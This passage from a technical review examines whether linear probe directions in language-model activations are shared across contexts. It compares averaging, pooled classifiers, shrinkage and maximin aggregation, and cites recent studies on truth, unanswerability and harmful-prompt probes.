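If the context-specific parts are as long as the shared one, the cosine of the average with the shared direction is 0.82 for two contexts, 0.89 for four and 0.96 for eleven. If they are r times as long, the cosine between two contexts' directions is 1/(1 + r²), and the cosine of the average over K contexts with the shared direction is 1/√(1 + r²/K). Reaching 0.95 therefore requires 10 contexts if pairs have a cosine of 0.5, but 84 if they have a cosine of 0.1.

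The pooled discriminant has no advantage in this model either, if the noise is equal along every axis and the contexts share a midpoint. Averaging leaves a remainder of the context-specific parts. This remainder is perpendicular to every context's deviation from the average, so the pooled covariance does not reduce its weight. Pooling helped in Example 2 because one context had a much longer specific part than the others.

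Real contexts can depart from the model in at least two ways. One is that some contexts are related to each other. Suppose 16 datasets come from four benchmarks, and datasets from the same benchmark have the same context-specific part. Averaging all 16 directions then works no better than averaging one from each benchmark, and gives a cosine of 0.89 instead of 0.97.

An artefact can also be common to all contexts, such as positive examples that are always longer than negative ones. Averaging and pooling both include it in the shared direction. If the artefact has the same length as the true shared direction and is perpendicular to it, the cosine of the average with the true direction never exceeds 0.71, however many contexts we add. The artefact also raises the cosine between two context directions from 0.5 to 0.67, which makes the contexts seem more similar.

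*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case. The paper trained probes to detect unanswerable questions, including ones nobody knows the answer to, such as whether mathematics was invented or discovered. Both datasets with questions of that kind took their answerable questions from collections of factual questions, while the unanswerable ones were written separately. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.91 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Agreement between the two datasets is therefore weak evidence of a direction for unanswerability.

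### Stitched directions

A direction that works in every training context may not capture anything the contexts share. Suppose we have 11 contexts with orthogonal directions, and the activations in each context vary only along that context's own direction. If we add the 11 directions together, then in any one context ten of them contribute only a constant to the score, and the remaining one ranks the examples correctly. The sum therefore combines 11 unrelated detectors, yet its AUROC in each context matches that of the context's own direction. If we centre the scores within each context, a single threshold also works for all of them.

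Real activations also vary along the other axes, which adds noise. The average of 11 orthogonal directions has a cosine of 1/√11, or 0.30, with each of them. With the noise level from the table above, the average would be 73% accurate, compared with 98% for each context's own direction. But if the concept's effect were 20 times the standard deviation of the noise, the average would still be 99.9% accurate.

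Effects of that size may not be unusual. In their follow-up study of probe similarity, Ying and colleagues estimated that the classes were more than 20 standard deviations apart along the best direction in every dataset. These estimates are probably too high, because the activations generally had more dimensions than there were examples, which makes it easy to find directions with almost no spread. A probe trained on pooled data can also find such directions.

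In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) consider the case where each experimental condition produces an arbitrary pattern of neural activity. With enough neurons, a linear classifier trained on all conditions can then separate any group of conditions from the rest, even if its members have nothing in common.

They showed this in an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. Linear classifiers on the network's last hidden layer could learn nearly all of these splits almost perfectly, including ones with no meaning. But when they trained the classifiers on some digits and tested them on others, only the odd/even and large/small splits scored significantly above chance.

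Ying and colleagues suggest that a truth probe trained on many domains stitches together domain-specific directions, and that only the separate directions affect what the model does. This may explain why the probe can detect truth in all of those domains but fail to improve answers when used for steering.

### The leave-one-context-out test

Researchers can test whether a direction is shared across contexts or combines parts specific to each context by fitting it on all contexts but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each context. The part specific to the left-out context did not affect the fit, so only a component that context shares with the others can help.

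In the shared-plus-specific model, the average of the directions from 11 training contexts has a cosine of 0.74 with each of those directions and 0.68 with the direction from a new context. If the contexts share nothing, these cosines are 0.30 and zero. As the number of training contexts grows from one, the cosine with a new context rises from 0.5 towards 0.71 if the contexts share a component, but stays at zero if they don't.

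Bernardi and colleagues call the accuracy on conditions left out of training "cross-condition generalization performance", and average it over every choice of conditions to leave out. They recorded neurons in monkeys that, on each trial, saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses and rewards followed one of two sets of rules, which switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. The concept is the set of rules in force, and the contexts are the other features of a trial, such as whether it brings a reward.

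After an image appeared, a classifier trained on all conditions could decode the rules from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9. When some conditions were left out of training, accuracy on those conditions was at chance. Just before the image appeared, the same area represented the rules in a form that generalised to left-out conditions. The arrangement of context directions can therefore change within about a second.

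Comparing directions is no substitute for testing on the context left out. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tested a probe for the framing of moral questions on each of four data sources, after fitting it without that source. Accuracy was at least 0.90 on three of the sources but low on the fourth. The directions fitted without one source had cosines of 0.73 to 0.90 with the direction fitted on all four. The paper takes this as evidence of stability, but the cosine was 0.835 even in the case where the probe failed.

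These cosines are not evidence of a shared direction, because the two fits being compared have three sources in common. If the four sources had orthogonal directions of equal length, the cosine between the average of three and the average of all four would still be √(3/4), or 0.87. With 11 sources, the cosine between the average of ten and the average of all 11 would be 0.95.

A direction that tracks an artefact common to all contexts also passes the leave-one-context-out test. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, word-frequency classifiers scored 1.000 on data from the training templates. On questions rewritten to avoid those templates, they fell to chance and the activation probe fell to 0.594. The probe had learned something beyond the wording, but much less than its accuracy on unseen sources suggested.

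A direction's failure on a new context is also ambiguous. The contexts may share nothing, or the training contexts may be too few or too similar for the fit to isolate what they share. Training on every context, as Ying and colleagues did for truth, cannot show which is the case, because a direction stitched together from context-specific ones would also work on all of them. Telling the two apart requires testing on further contexts that were not used in training.

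Transfer results also depend on the measure of success. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on two of three kinds of unanswerable question and tested them on the third. Across five models, the AUROC was 0.67–0.80 on maths problems with missing information, 0.87–0.94 on questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and 0.68–0.86 on questions nobody can answer. These are upper bounds, because the researchers picked the layer that worked best on the third kind.

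The probes could thus rank examples fairly well, but their thresholds didn't transfer, because the datasets had different baselines along the partly shared direction. In the two models where the researchers examined this, a threshold set on the training data flagged 94–99% of the maths problems as unanswerable and none of the questions about passages, although half of the items in each dataset were unanswerable.

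### Measures of agreement

The plain cosine is the simplest measure of agreement, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how high it could be. Even two estimates from the same context differ, because each uses a limited sample. Researchers can measure this difference by splitting the context's data in half, estimating a direction from each half, and comparing the two. Kamiński and colleagues found angles of 14–29° between directions estimated this way, or cosines of about 0.97 to 0.87. An angle of 25° between two contexts could therefore be due entirely to sampling noise.

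The choice of estimator can have a much larger effect. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applied three estimators to the same Llama-3.1-8B activations to find a direction for how the model resolves conflicting instructions. The mean absolute cosine was 0.02 between the difference in means and its covariance-corrected version, 0.07 between the difference in means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the covariance-corrected version and logistic regression. All three directions separated the classes cleanly. Cosines between directions from different contexts, including refusal directions from different sources, are therefore comparable only if the estimator is the same.

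The weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes is called the Mahalanobis cosine. For directions u and v it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu)·√(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The numerator is the covariance between the scores u·h and v·h, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

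The measure closely fit transfer between truth datasets, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.56 for the plain cosine. That result came from comparing each probe with one trained on the test dataset. In their follow-up, Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and layers, and with datasets on gender and general language tasks. The measure's R² stayed above 0.93, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

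They also explain why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the two classes' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are balanced and the scores normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

and, when the best direction separates the classes well,

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

The AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine (cos_Σ) both rise steeply around s = 0 and then flatten, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45. At s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. The AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.56·cos_Σ.

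The high R² is less surprising given this, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of the best probe for a dataset must classify that dataset well. The measure also doesn't save any labelling, because fitting the reference probe takes labelled data from the new context, and one could test the old probe directly on that data. The measure's main use is to show whether a low plain cosine reflects a real difference.

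The measure also works less well when the reference is a difference-in-means direction; the R² fell to 0.79. Ignoring the correlations between axes and using only the variance along each axis reduced the R² on general language tasks to 0.002.

Bernardi and colleagues use another measure, the parallelism score. They pair conditions on either side of a split, compute the direction from one side to the other for each pair, and measure how parallel these directions are. When there are several possible pairings, they report the highest score and compare it with the scores from shuffled data. Random patterns of activity give nearly orthogonal directions and a score near zero. A high parallelism score usually goes with good accuracy on unseen conditions, but the score doesn't account for noise.

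### How training makes directions parallel

Whether a concept's directions in different contexts end up parallel depends on the model's training. Yang and colleagues solve this exactly for a small linear network with two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They track the cosine between the shape direction for red examples and the one for blue examples.

The mean activations of the four classes can be split into an overall mean, a shape part, a colour part and an interaction. The shape part is the same for both colours, so it is the shared direction. The interaction is the context-specific part, and adds to the shape direction for one colour what it subtracts for the other. If ν is the squared length of the interaction divided by that of the shape part, the cosine is

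(1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

It is 1 with no interaction, 0.5 when ν is one third, and 0 when the two parts are equally long.

At the end of training, the network's ν is √(ν_in·ν_out), the geometric mean of the ν of its inputs and the ν of the outputs it learns to produce. If either is zero, a concept's directions become perfectly parallel across contexts. A network trained to report shape and colour as separate labels has ν_out = 0. This is consistent with the results from Bernardi and colleagues' digit network, in which only the two concepts the network had to report generalised to new digits.

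Yang and colleagues note that ν_out need not be small for next-token prediction, the task language models learn. Suppose the shape directions have a cosine of 0 in the inputs (ν_in = 1) and 0.6 in the targets (ν_out = 0.25). A network with one hidden layer then ends training with a cosine of 0.33. With six hidden layers, the cosine in the last layer reaches 0.53, and it approaches the targets' 0.6 as depth increases. We should therefore expect partial overlap when neither the inputs nor the targets represent the concept perfectly consistently.

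The cosine can also peak before training ends. If the initial weights are very small and the shape part dominates the interaction in inputs and targets combined, the cosine comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. With large initial weights, it never exceeds the final value. Two models trained on the same data can therefore differ in how parallel their directions are, depending on the size of their initial weights and how long they trained.

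Most networks are nonlinear. With ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero, a lack of interaction in the targets no longer guarantees parallel directions. In the case Yang and colleagues solve, the cosine stays at 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape part. As the interaction increasingly dominates, the cosine falls towards −1, so training on perfectly consistent labels could still produce opposed directions.

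They also prove that, for two kinds of nonlinearity, including ReLU, applying the function to a very wide layer never strengthens the cosine and generally weakens it. They tested this in the language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they read. The concepts were 18 differences between two languages, such as English and Spanish, each represented by 80 word pairs. The cosines rose for all 18, but probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

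The theory covers two binary concepts under strong symmetry assumptions and has no exact solution for deep nonlinear networks, but small image networks followed its main predictions. Directions were more parallel in later layers and in deeper networks, and their parallelism peaked higher when the initial weights were smaller. This is some reason to compare several layers before concluding that a concept has no shared direction.

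### Evidence from two concepts

Probe directions for machine-generated text are fairly close to parallel across datasets. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3-8B activations from 16 datasets in four benchmarks, which covered different subject areas, languages, text generators and writing tasks. The probe directions were highly similar within each benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks.

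Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others. The average AUROC on an unseen dataset ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, but these averages cover only transfer within a benchmark, where the directions were most alike. This pattern suggests that related datasets share some context-specific parts of their directions, so the 16 datasets provide less independent evidence than 16 unrelated ones would. Quaremba and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a universal direction, since other features of the text could explain some of the agreement.

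Results for unanswerable questions are more mixed. Kamiński and colleagues tested probes on six models and six datasets, two for each of three kinds of unanswerable question. The probes transferred well between the two maths datasets (AUROC 0.77–0.97) and between the two datasets of questions about passages (0.77–0.90). Transfer between maths and passages depended heavily on the layer. The AUROC was 0.66–0.94 at the layer that worked best within four of the datasets, but 0.38–0.94 for the same pairs when the researchers chose the layer using all six.

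Probes for questions nobody can answer seemed to use a separate direction. Probes trained on one dataset of such questions scored about 0.995 on it but only 0.46–0.57 on one of the maths datasets. In all six models, the direction for these questions was also further by angle from the directions for the other two kinds than those two were from each other. But after the researchers rescaled the activations by their pooled covariance, it was not significantly further in any model, and in three it was significantly closer. Removing the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict also improved transfer to maths in all six models, substantially in three. The researchers conclude that it remains unclear whether these questions have a separate direction.

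The clearest failure came when probes trained on single questions were tested on conversations in which a user revealed a task one piece at a time. The probes had to classify whether the model had enough information yet. In three of four models, they scored 0.20–0.55 at the middle and late layers, often ranking complete requests as more underspecified than incomplete ones. The direction estimated from conversations was 57–81° away from the space spanned by the single-question directions.

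Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.93, but a word-frequency classifier on the user's messages reached 0.91, so the conversation direction may represent how much the user has said so far rather than whether the question is answerable. If so, averaging it with the single-question directions would combine two different concepts.

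## Estimation noise: mean differences and trained classifiers

Because of sampling noise, even two halves of one context's data give different directions. This noise affects trained classifiers much more than it affects the difference in means. A classifier trained on pooled data can therefore do worse in a new context than a plain average of mean differences, even though the classifier uses more of the information in the data.

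### Why a discriminant amplifies noise

When the axes are uncorrelated, the discriminant S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) divides the mean difference along each axis by that axis's variance. With n examples of each class, the mean difference along an axis with variance λ has a standard error of √(2λ/n). Dividing by λ turns this into √(2/(nλ)). The discriminant therefore has the largest errors along the axes with the least variance, where the mean difference was most precise.

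Suppose the concept moves activations by 2 along an axis with variance 1 and has no effect along a second axis with variance 0.01. With 20 examples per class, a typical error in the mean difference along the second axis is 0.03, so the mean difference points almost exactly in the right direction. The discriminant divides each component by its variance, which raises that error to 3.2. The discriminant is then about (2, 3.2), and its cosine with the concept's true effect is 0.53.

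In the original context, activations hardly vary along the second axis, so the discriminant's wrong weight there adds little to the scores, and both directions have an AUROC of 0.92. But if the second axis has a variance of 1 in a new context, the discriminant's AUROC drops to 0.77, while the mean difference's stays at 0.92.

The example treats the variances as known, but in practice they are also estimated from the sample. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. Logistic regression doesn't invert a matrix, but with more dimensions than examples, many directions can separate the training classes perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that in this case logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest margin as its penalty shrinks to zero. That direction depends on the examples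 closest to the boundary, which change from sample to sample.

You can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether the probe relies on low-variance axes. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), linear probes could read a two-dimensional position almost perfectly from both a trained and an untrained network. Position accounted for 99% of the variance in the trained network's features, but only about 20% in the untrained network's.

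### Weights and patterns

The example from Marks and Tegmark showed that a classifier's weights can differ from the mean difference even without sampling noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, while a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

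In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a distractor, such as a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the distractor. The best filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0). Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly place half of it in the second channel.

The mismatch is larger in another example, where the classes differ only in the first channel but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This weighting raises the correlation between score and class to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first channel alone.

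To turn a filter w into a pattern a, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance matrix Σ of the measurements:

a ∝ Σw

A discriminant's pattern is a multiple of the mean difference Δ. The total covariance is the within-class covariance S plus a term for the gap between the classes, π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, where π is the share of positives. Multiplying this by the discriminant's weights, S⁻¹Δ, gives Δ plus another multiple of Δ. Averaging mean differences is therefore the same as averaging patterns, apart from their lengths.

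A filter transfers only if the noise has the same structure in the new context. If the distractor enters the second channel with the opposite sign there, the filter (1, −1) returns the signal plus twice the distractor. The pattern (1, 0) returns the signal plus the distractor in both contexts. Averaging the filters from the two contexts, (1, −1) and (1, 1), gives this pattern. A discriminant trained on the pooled data gives the same direction, because the opposite correlations between the channels cancel in the covariance.

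### How much the estimates vary

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared the stability of weights, patterns and mean differences on real activations. They recorded hidden states from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models reasoned step by step on 25 tasks. They copied each hidden state into a run in which the model had to answer directly, and labelled the state by whether that run gave the correct answer. Logistic regression probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

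They divided each task's questions into five groups and trained every probe five times, leaving out a different group each time. For the least similar pair among the five versions, the median cosine between weight vectors was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for both the patterns and the mean differences. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen.

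Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions, so directions from samples with no shared questions would be less similar. If the errors from different groups of questions add up, a cosine of 0.82 between overlapping sets corresponds to about 0.3 for separate samples of the same size, and 0.99 corresponds to about 0.96. These estimates are somewhat low because they are based on the least similar pairs.

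Alpman and Altun split their data into halves of 54 to 150 examples and compared the directions estimated from each half. The cosine between the two directions was 0.78–0.97 for the difference in means, but only 0.08–0.18 for a discriminant with moderate regularisation (γ = 0.3).

### Shrinkage within one model and between models

As γ increases from 0 to 1, the direction computed with the blended covariance S(γ) changes from the discriminant to the difference in means.

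Using the covariance can help considerably on new examples from the training dataset. Sadeghi and Becker tested such a family for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases, the AUROC was highest near the setting equivalent to γ = 0.5, where it reached 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means.

In the transfer tests by Alpman and Altun, the contexts are the source models. They used six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), which gives 30 ordered pairs. For each pair they fitted the rotation between the two activation spaces on 600 unlabelled sentences.

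The four main tasks were to separate harmful from harmless requests (hh-rlhf), unsafe from safe prompts (XSTest), false from true answers (TruthfulQA) and hard from easy maths problems (MATH-500). The training sets had 108 to 300 examples, far fewer than the 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions of the activations. For XSTest, the training prompts came from a different dataset, JailbreakBench.

The table gives the median AUROC for the first 12 pairs. In each cell, the first number is for a probe carried over from another model, and the second is for a probe trained on the target model.

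| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 (difference in means) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| XSTest | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.79 |

Transfer improved with shrinkage on every task. On TruthfulQA, most of the improvement came by γ = 0.9, without lowering the AUROC within one model. Going from γ = 0.9 to 1 raised transfer only from 0.81 to 0.82 and lowered the AUROC within one model from 0.93 to 0.87. The other three tasks had no such trade-off, since the difference in means did at least as well as the alternatives even within one model.

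The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo gave a similar result. Transfer did not rise at every step but was still highest at γ = 1 on all four tasks. With activations from a slightly earlier layer, γ = 0.9 was marginally better than γ = 1 on XSTest and TruthfulQA. The evidence is therefore stronger for heavy shrinkage than for ignoring the covariance completely.

Probes for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) were an exception. When trained on one dataset and tested on another with different wording, they transferred better with logistic regression (0.83) than with the difference in means (0.78).

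How much moderate shrinkage hurts performance may also depend on how one connects the models. At γ = 0.5, the transferred TruthfulQA probes kept only about 56% of their above-chance AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between three models at similar settings and kept 81–91%, using a different kind of linear map fitted on 12,800 texts.

### Sampling noise or features of the source?

Trained classifiers seem to have problems besides sampling noise, which more data should reduce. Alpman and Altun predicted that the lead of the difference in means over logistic regression would shrink as the training set grew, but the prediction failed on all four tasks. On XSTest, the lead grew from 0.034 with 50 examples to 0.064 with 200.

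For TruthfulQA, they also fixed γ at 0.1 and increased the training set from 30 to 300 examples. The AUROC within one model rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but the AUROC for transfer to other models fell from 0.72 to 0.62. This suggests that the more precise discriminant relied on real features of the source model that the target models lacked.

Low-variance axes are a problem because they differ more from sample to sample and correspond less well between models. In all 120 combinations of task and model pair, axes with more variance in the source model tended to match the target model better.

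The difference in means also has source-specific parts. Alpman and Altun found an agreement of 0.21–0.63 between two models' mean differences in the first 12 pairs, after correcting for sampling noise and for the limited reach of the rotation. An agreement of 1 would mean no mismatch. More examples from the same source cannot remove the remaining mismatch, but averaging over sources might.

### Why ordinary tuning picks too little regularisation

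Researchers usually choose the strength of regularisation by cross-validation, which fits the probe on part of the training data and tests it on the rest. If both parts come from the same contexts, the test cannot detect weights that would fail in other contexts. In the two-axis example, the large weight on the quiet axis barely lowered the AUROC in its own context, so shrinking it would barely improve the cross-validation score. A probe can also raise its score by cancelling noise in ways that work only in the training contexts.

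In the tests between models, logistic regression tuned on the source reached an AUROC of 0.91 on XSTest, 0.80 on TruthfulQA and 0.70 on MATH-500. The difference in means, which has nothing to tune, reached 0.97, 0.82 and 0.78 on the same benchmarks. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on XSTest, the transferred mean difference caught 81% of unsafe prompts, while the tuned logistic regression caught 51%.

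The problem also appears within a single model when the dataset changes. Alpman and Altun trained probes on JailbreakBench and tested them on XSTest. As the training set grew from 50 to 200 examples, cross-validation selected weaker penalties, and the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.98 to 0.96. It fell in all six models, while the AUROC of the difference in means stayed at 0.98.

One remedy is to hold out whole contexts when choosing the penalty, as in the leave-one-context-out test. The final evaluation then needs another context, because the held-out ones were already used to choose the penalty.

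### Averaging over source models

Alpman and Altun tested averaging with each of the six models as the target. They used only sources from other families, so a Qwen target got its directions from Gemma, Llama and OLMo. They compared the average with the median result from a single source and with a mean difference estimated in the target itself. Averaging closed 46% of the gap between these two baselines on XSTest, 44% on TruthfulQA and 38% on MATH-500.

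The gaps were small to begin with, so the median gains in AUROC were only 0.006, 0.018 and 0.012. The percentages also leave out targets where a single source beat the target's own direction, an exclusion the researchers chose after seeing the results. Still, averaging beat the median single source for at least five of the six targets on every task. It also came within about 0.01 of the best single source, and identifying that source would require labels from the target.

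Most of the benefit came from the first few sources. Adding a second family raised the AUROC by 0.003–0.011, and adding a third by 0.0006–0.0036.

Alpman and Altun also compared averaging with a logistic regression trained on the rotated activations of all the sources together:

| Task | Average of mean differences | Pooled logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | 0.98 | 0.92 |
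| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MATH-500 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The methods compared here differ in estimator as well as procedure, so the comparison doesn't show that pooling itself is harmful. Logistic regression from a single source had a median AUROC of about 0.90 on XSTest, 0.80 on TruthfulQA and 0.68 on MATH-500. Pooling therefore seems to have helped the classifier on all three, but the pooled classifier beat the averaged direction only on TruthfulQA, where using the covariance also helped most within one model.

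The six models span only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the pairs are not independent because they share models. An interval that accounts for this dependence includes zero for XSTest. For MATH-500, the interval includes zero once it also accounts for the small test set of 108 problems.

The result may not carry over to contexts within one model, such as topics or languages, which need no rotation. The source probes were also all trained on the same labelled texts, so averaging them cannot remove errors caused by the choice of texts. Consistent with this, averaging improved agreement with the target's direction but hardly changed agreement between halves of the data.

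### Many contexts or many examples per context

When each context has its own examples, averaging reduces both sampling noise and context-specific parts. We can add noise to the earlier model, in which the context-specific parts are r times as long as the shared direction. Suppose the shared direction has length one and the noise variances along all axes add up to T. With n positive and n negative examples in each of K contexts, the cosine between the average and the shared direction becomes about

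1/√(1 + r²/K + 2T/(Kn))

The last term depends only on the total number of examples, Kn, and the middle term only on the number of contexts. If the total number of labelled examples is fixed, the best choice is therefore to spread them over as many contexts as possible.

The next table assumes r = 1, T = 5 and a total of 100 positives and 100 negatives. T = 5 is realistic because the split-half cosines of 0.78–0.97 imply values of roughly 2 to 8 on this scale.

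| Contexts | Examples per class in each | Cosine with shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 |

With only two contexts, even unlimited examples would not raise the cosine above the noise-free value of 0.82.

Averaging gives a small, noisy context as much influence as a large one. Suppose one context has 190 examples per class and the other has 10. With r² = 1, averaging is still slightly better than pooling, with a cosine of 0.75 against 0.72. With r² = 0.1, the context directions are nearly parallel and noise matters more, so pooling is better, with a cosine of 0.94 against 0.87. Having few examples per context therefore favours pooling when the context directions are similar.

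Having few examples per context is a stronger reason to pool for trained classifiers than for mean differences, because each separate classifier has to estimate its own covariance. Suppose there are ten contexts with 112 examples each in 100 dimensions, and all of them have the same concept direction, which we know exactly, and the same normal noise along every axis. No covariance correction is then needed, so any error comes from estimating the covariance.

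A discriminant from one context has a cosine of about 0.3 with the true direction. Averaging the discriminants from all ten contexts raises the cosine to about 0.67. Combining the ten covariance estimates and inverting the result once gives 0.95. With fewer than 100 examples per context, the separate covariance matrices would have no inverse without shrinkage, but the combined matrix could still have one.

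## Fitting a stable direction with context labels

Plain averaging uses context labels only to split the data, then weights every context equally. Other methods use the labels to look for a direction that works well in all the training contexts. Some adjust the weights of the average, and others penalise a probe for behaving differently across contexts. A recent method, CARE, fits a shared direction together with a separate correction for each context.

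### Choosing weights for the worst context

Along a unit vector u, the gap between the class means in context c is u·d_c. Maximin aggregation picks the u whose smallest gap in any context is as large as possible. One finds it by taking a weighted average of the context directions,

Σ w_c·d_c, where every w_c ≥ 0 and the weights add up to one

and choosing the weights that make this average as short as possible. Parts that differ between contexts can cancel one another, which shortens the average, but no choice of weights can cancel a part that all the contexts share.

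The idea comes from linear regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, looked for the coefficients that explain the most variance in the worst context. They proved that the answer is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the contexts' coefficients. They measured distance using the covariance of the inputs, which they assumed was the same in every context. The ordinary length used above instead treats all axes alike.

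In their example, the first coefficient is always 1 and the second varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooling gives (1, 1), which makes predictions of the wrong sign whenever the second coefficient is below −1. Maximin aggregation gives (1, 0). It also gives (1, 0) in Example 2, where the context directions were (1, 3), (1, 0) and (1, 0), and this is exactly the shared axis. The plain average had a cosine of 0.71 with that axis, and the pooled discriminant had a cosine of 0.99.

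Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014), in *Magging*, turned this into a procedure that takes little computation. It makes a separate estimate for each context, then solves for the weights. They simulated 50 recordings of a common signal made of two frequencies, and added seven other frequencies, drawn at random from 100, to each recording. Averaging and pooling gave the same estimate, which looked little like the common signal, while the maximin weights recovered it quite well. They also proved that the result is accurate if the estimate from every context is accurate, which is hard to achieve when some contexts have few examples.

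*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes the maximin effect as what all groups have in common, without the effects that only some of them have. That description fits Example 2 but isn't true in general. Suppose d_A is (0.1, 0.3) instead of (1, 3). The shortest weighted average is d_A itself, because it is shorter than any mixture with (1, 0). Its cosine with the first axis is 0.32, compared with 0.99 for the plain average. One context with a weak effect can therefore determine the whole result. Scaling all directions to length one first raises the cosine to 0.81, but the plain average of the scaled directions still does better, at 0.93.

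The method also has no advantage over plain averaging when all the contexts deviate from the shared direction equally and in unrelated ways. In the shared-plus-specific model from earlier, the shortest average then has equal weights, so it is the plain average.

If two context directions are opposite, the shortest weighted average of the directions, called the maximin vector, is zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat this as a useful warning that no single set of coefficients is safe. Adding a context either leaves the maximin vector unchanged or brings it closer to zero, so an outlier can't make the vector longer, though it can reduce it to zero.

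### Weights below zero

Maximin aggregation can't go beyond the range of the training contexts. Take two contexts with directions (1, 3) and (1, 1). The shortest average with non-negative weights is (1, 1), although the contexts agree only on the first axis. If we allow negative weights, −0.5 and 1.5 give

−0.5·(1, 3) + 1.5·(1, 1) = (1, 0)

This assumes that the effect on the second axis, which was 3 in one context and 1 in the other, could take any value in a third context.

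Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, arrive at the same vector from another starting point. They write each context's classifier as a common vector plus a combination of k specific vectors:

w_c = w_common + γ_c1·u_1 + … + γ_ck·u_k

Many choices of w_common give the same classifiers, because one can move components between it and the specific vectors. Piratla and colleagues prove that requiring w_common to be perpendicular to all the u's makes it unique. This unique w_common is the part of the true common signal that no combination of the specific signals can reproduce.

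They also show that with k = 0, w_common is the plain average of the context classifiers, and with k one less than the number of contexts, it is the shortest combination whose weights add up to one, where weights can be negative. The best k usually lies between these two values. The plain average reduces noise the most but keeps any context-specific effect that doesn't average to zero. The shortest combination removes the context-specific effects but amplifies noise. In the example above, its weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give five times the noise variance of equal weights.

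In practice, the common and specific vectors are trained together as the last layer of a neural network. The loss has three terms: the error of the full classifier, the error of the common part alone, and a penalty that keeps the parts perpendicular. On handwritten characters from 76 writers, pooled training scored 85.5% when tested on new writers. The split classifier scored slightly lower, 84.4%, when trained with only the first term, which doesn't determine which part is common and which is specific. With all three terms, it scored 87.3%.

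The benefit shrank as the number of contexts grew. On spoken words from 100 speakers, the decomposition raised accuracy on new speakers from 80.0% to 81.4%. With 1,000 speakers, it raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.3%, probably because so many speakers already cover most of the variation.

### Penalties on a single probe

One can also train a single probe on all the data with a modified training objective, rather than combining separately trained directions. The three best-known methods are group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Let L_c be the probe's average loss in context c.

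| Method | What it minimises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | the largest L_c | new data are some mixture of the training groups |
| V-REx | average L_c + λ·variance of the L_c | new data differ as the training contexts do, perhaps more strongly |
| IRM | sum of the L_c + λ·sum of the g_c² | the concept's relation to stable features is the same everywhere, and other relations vary |

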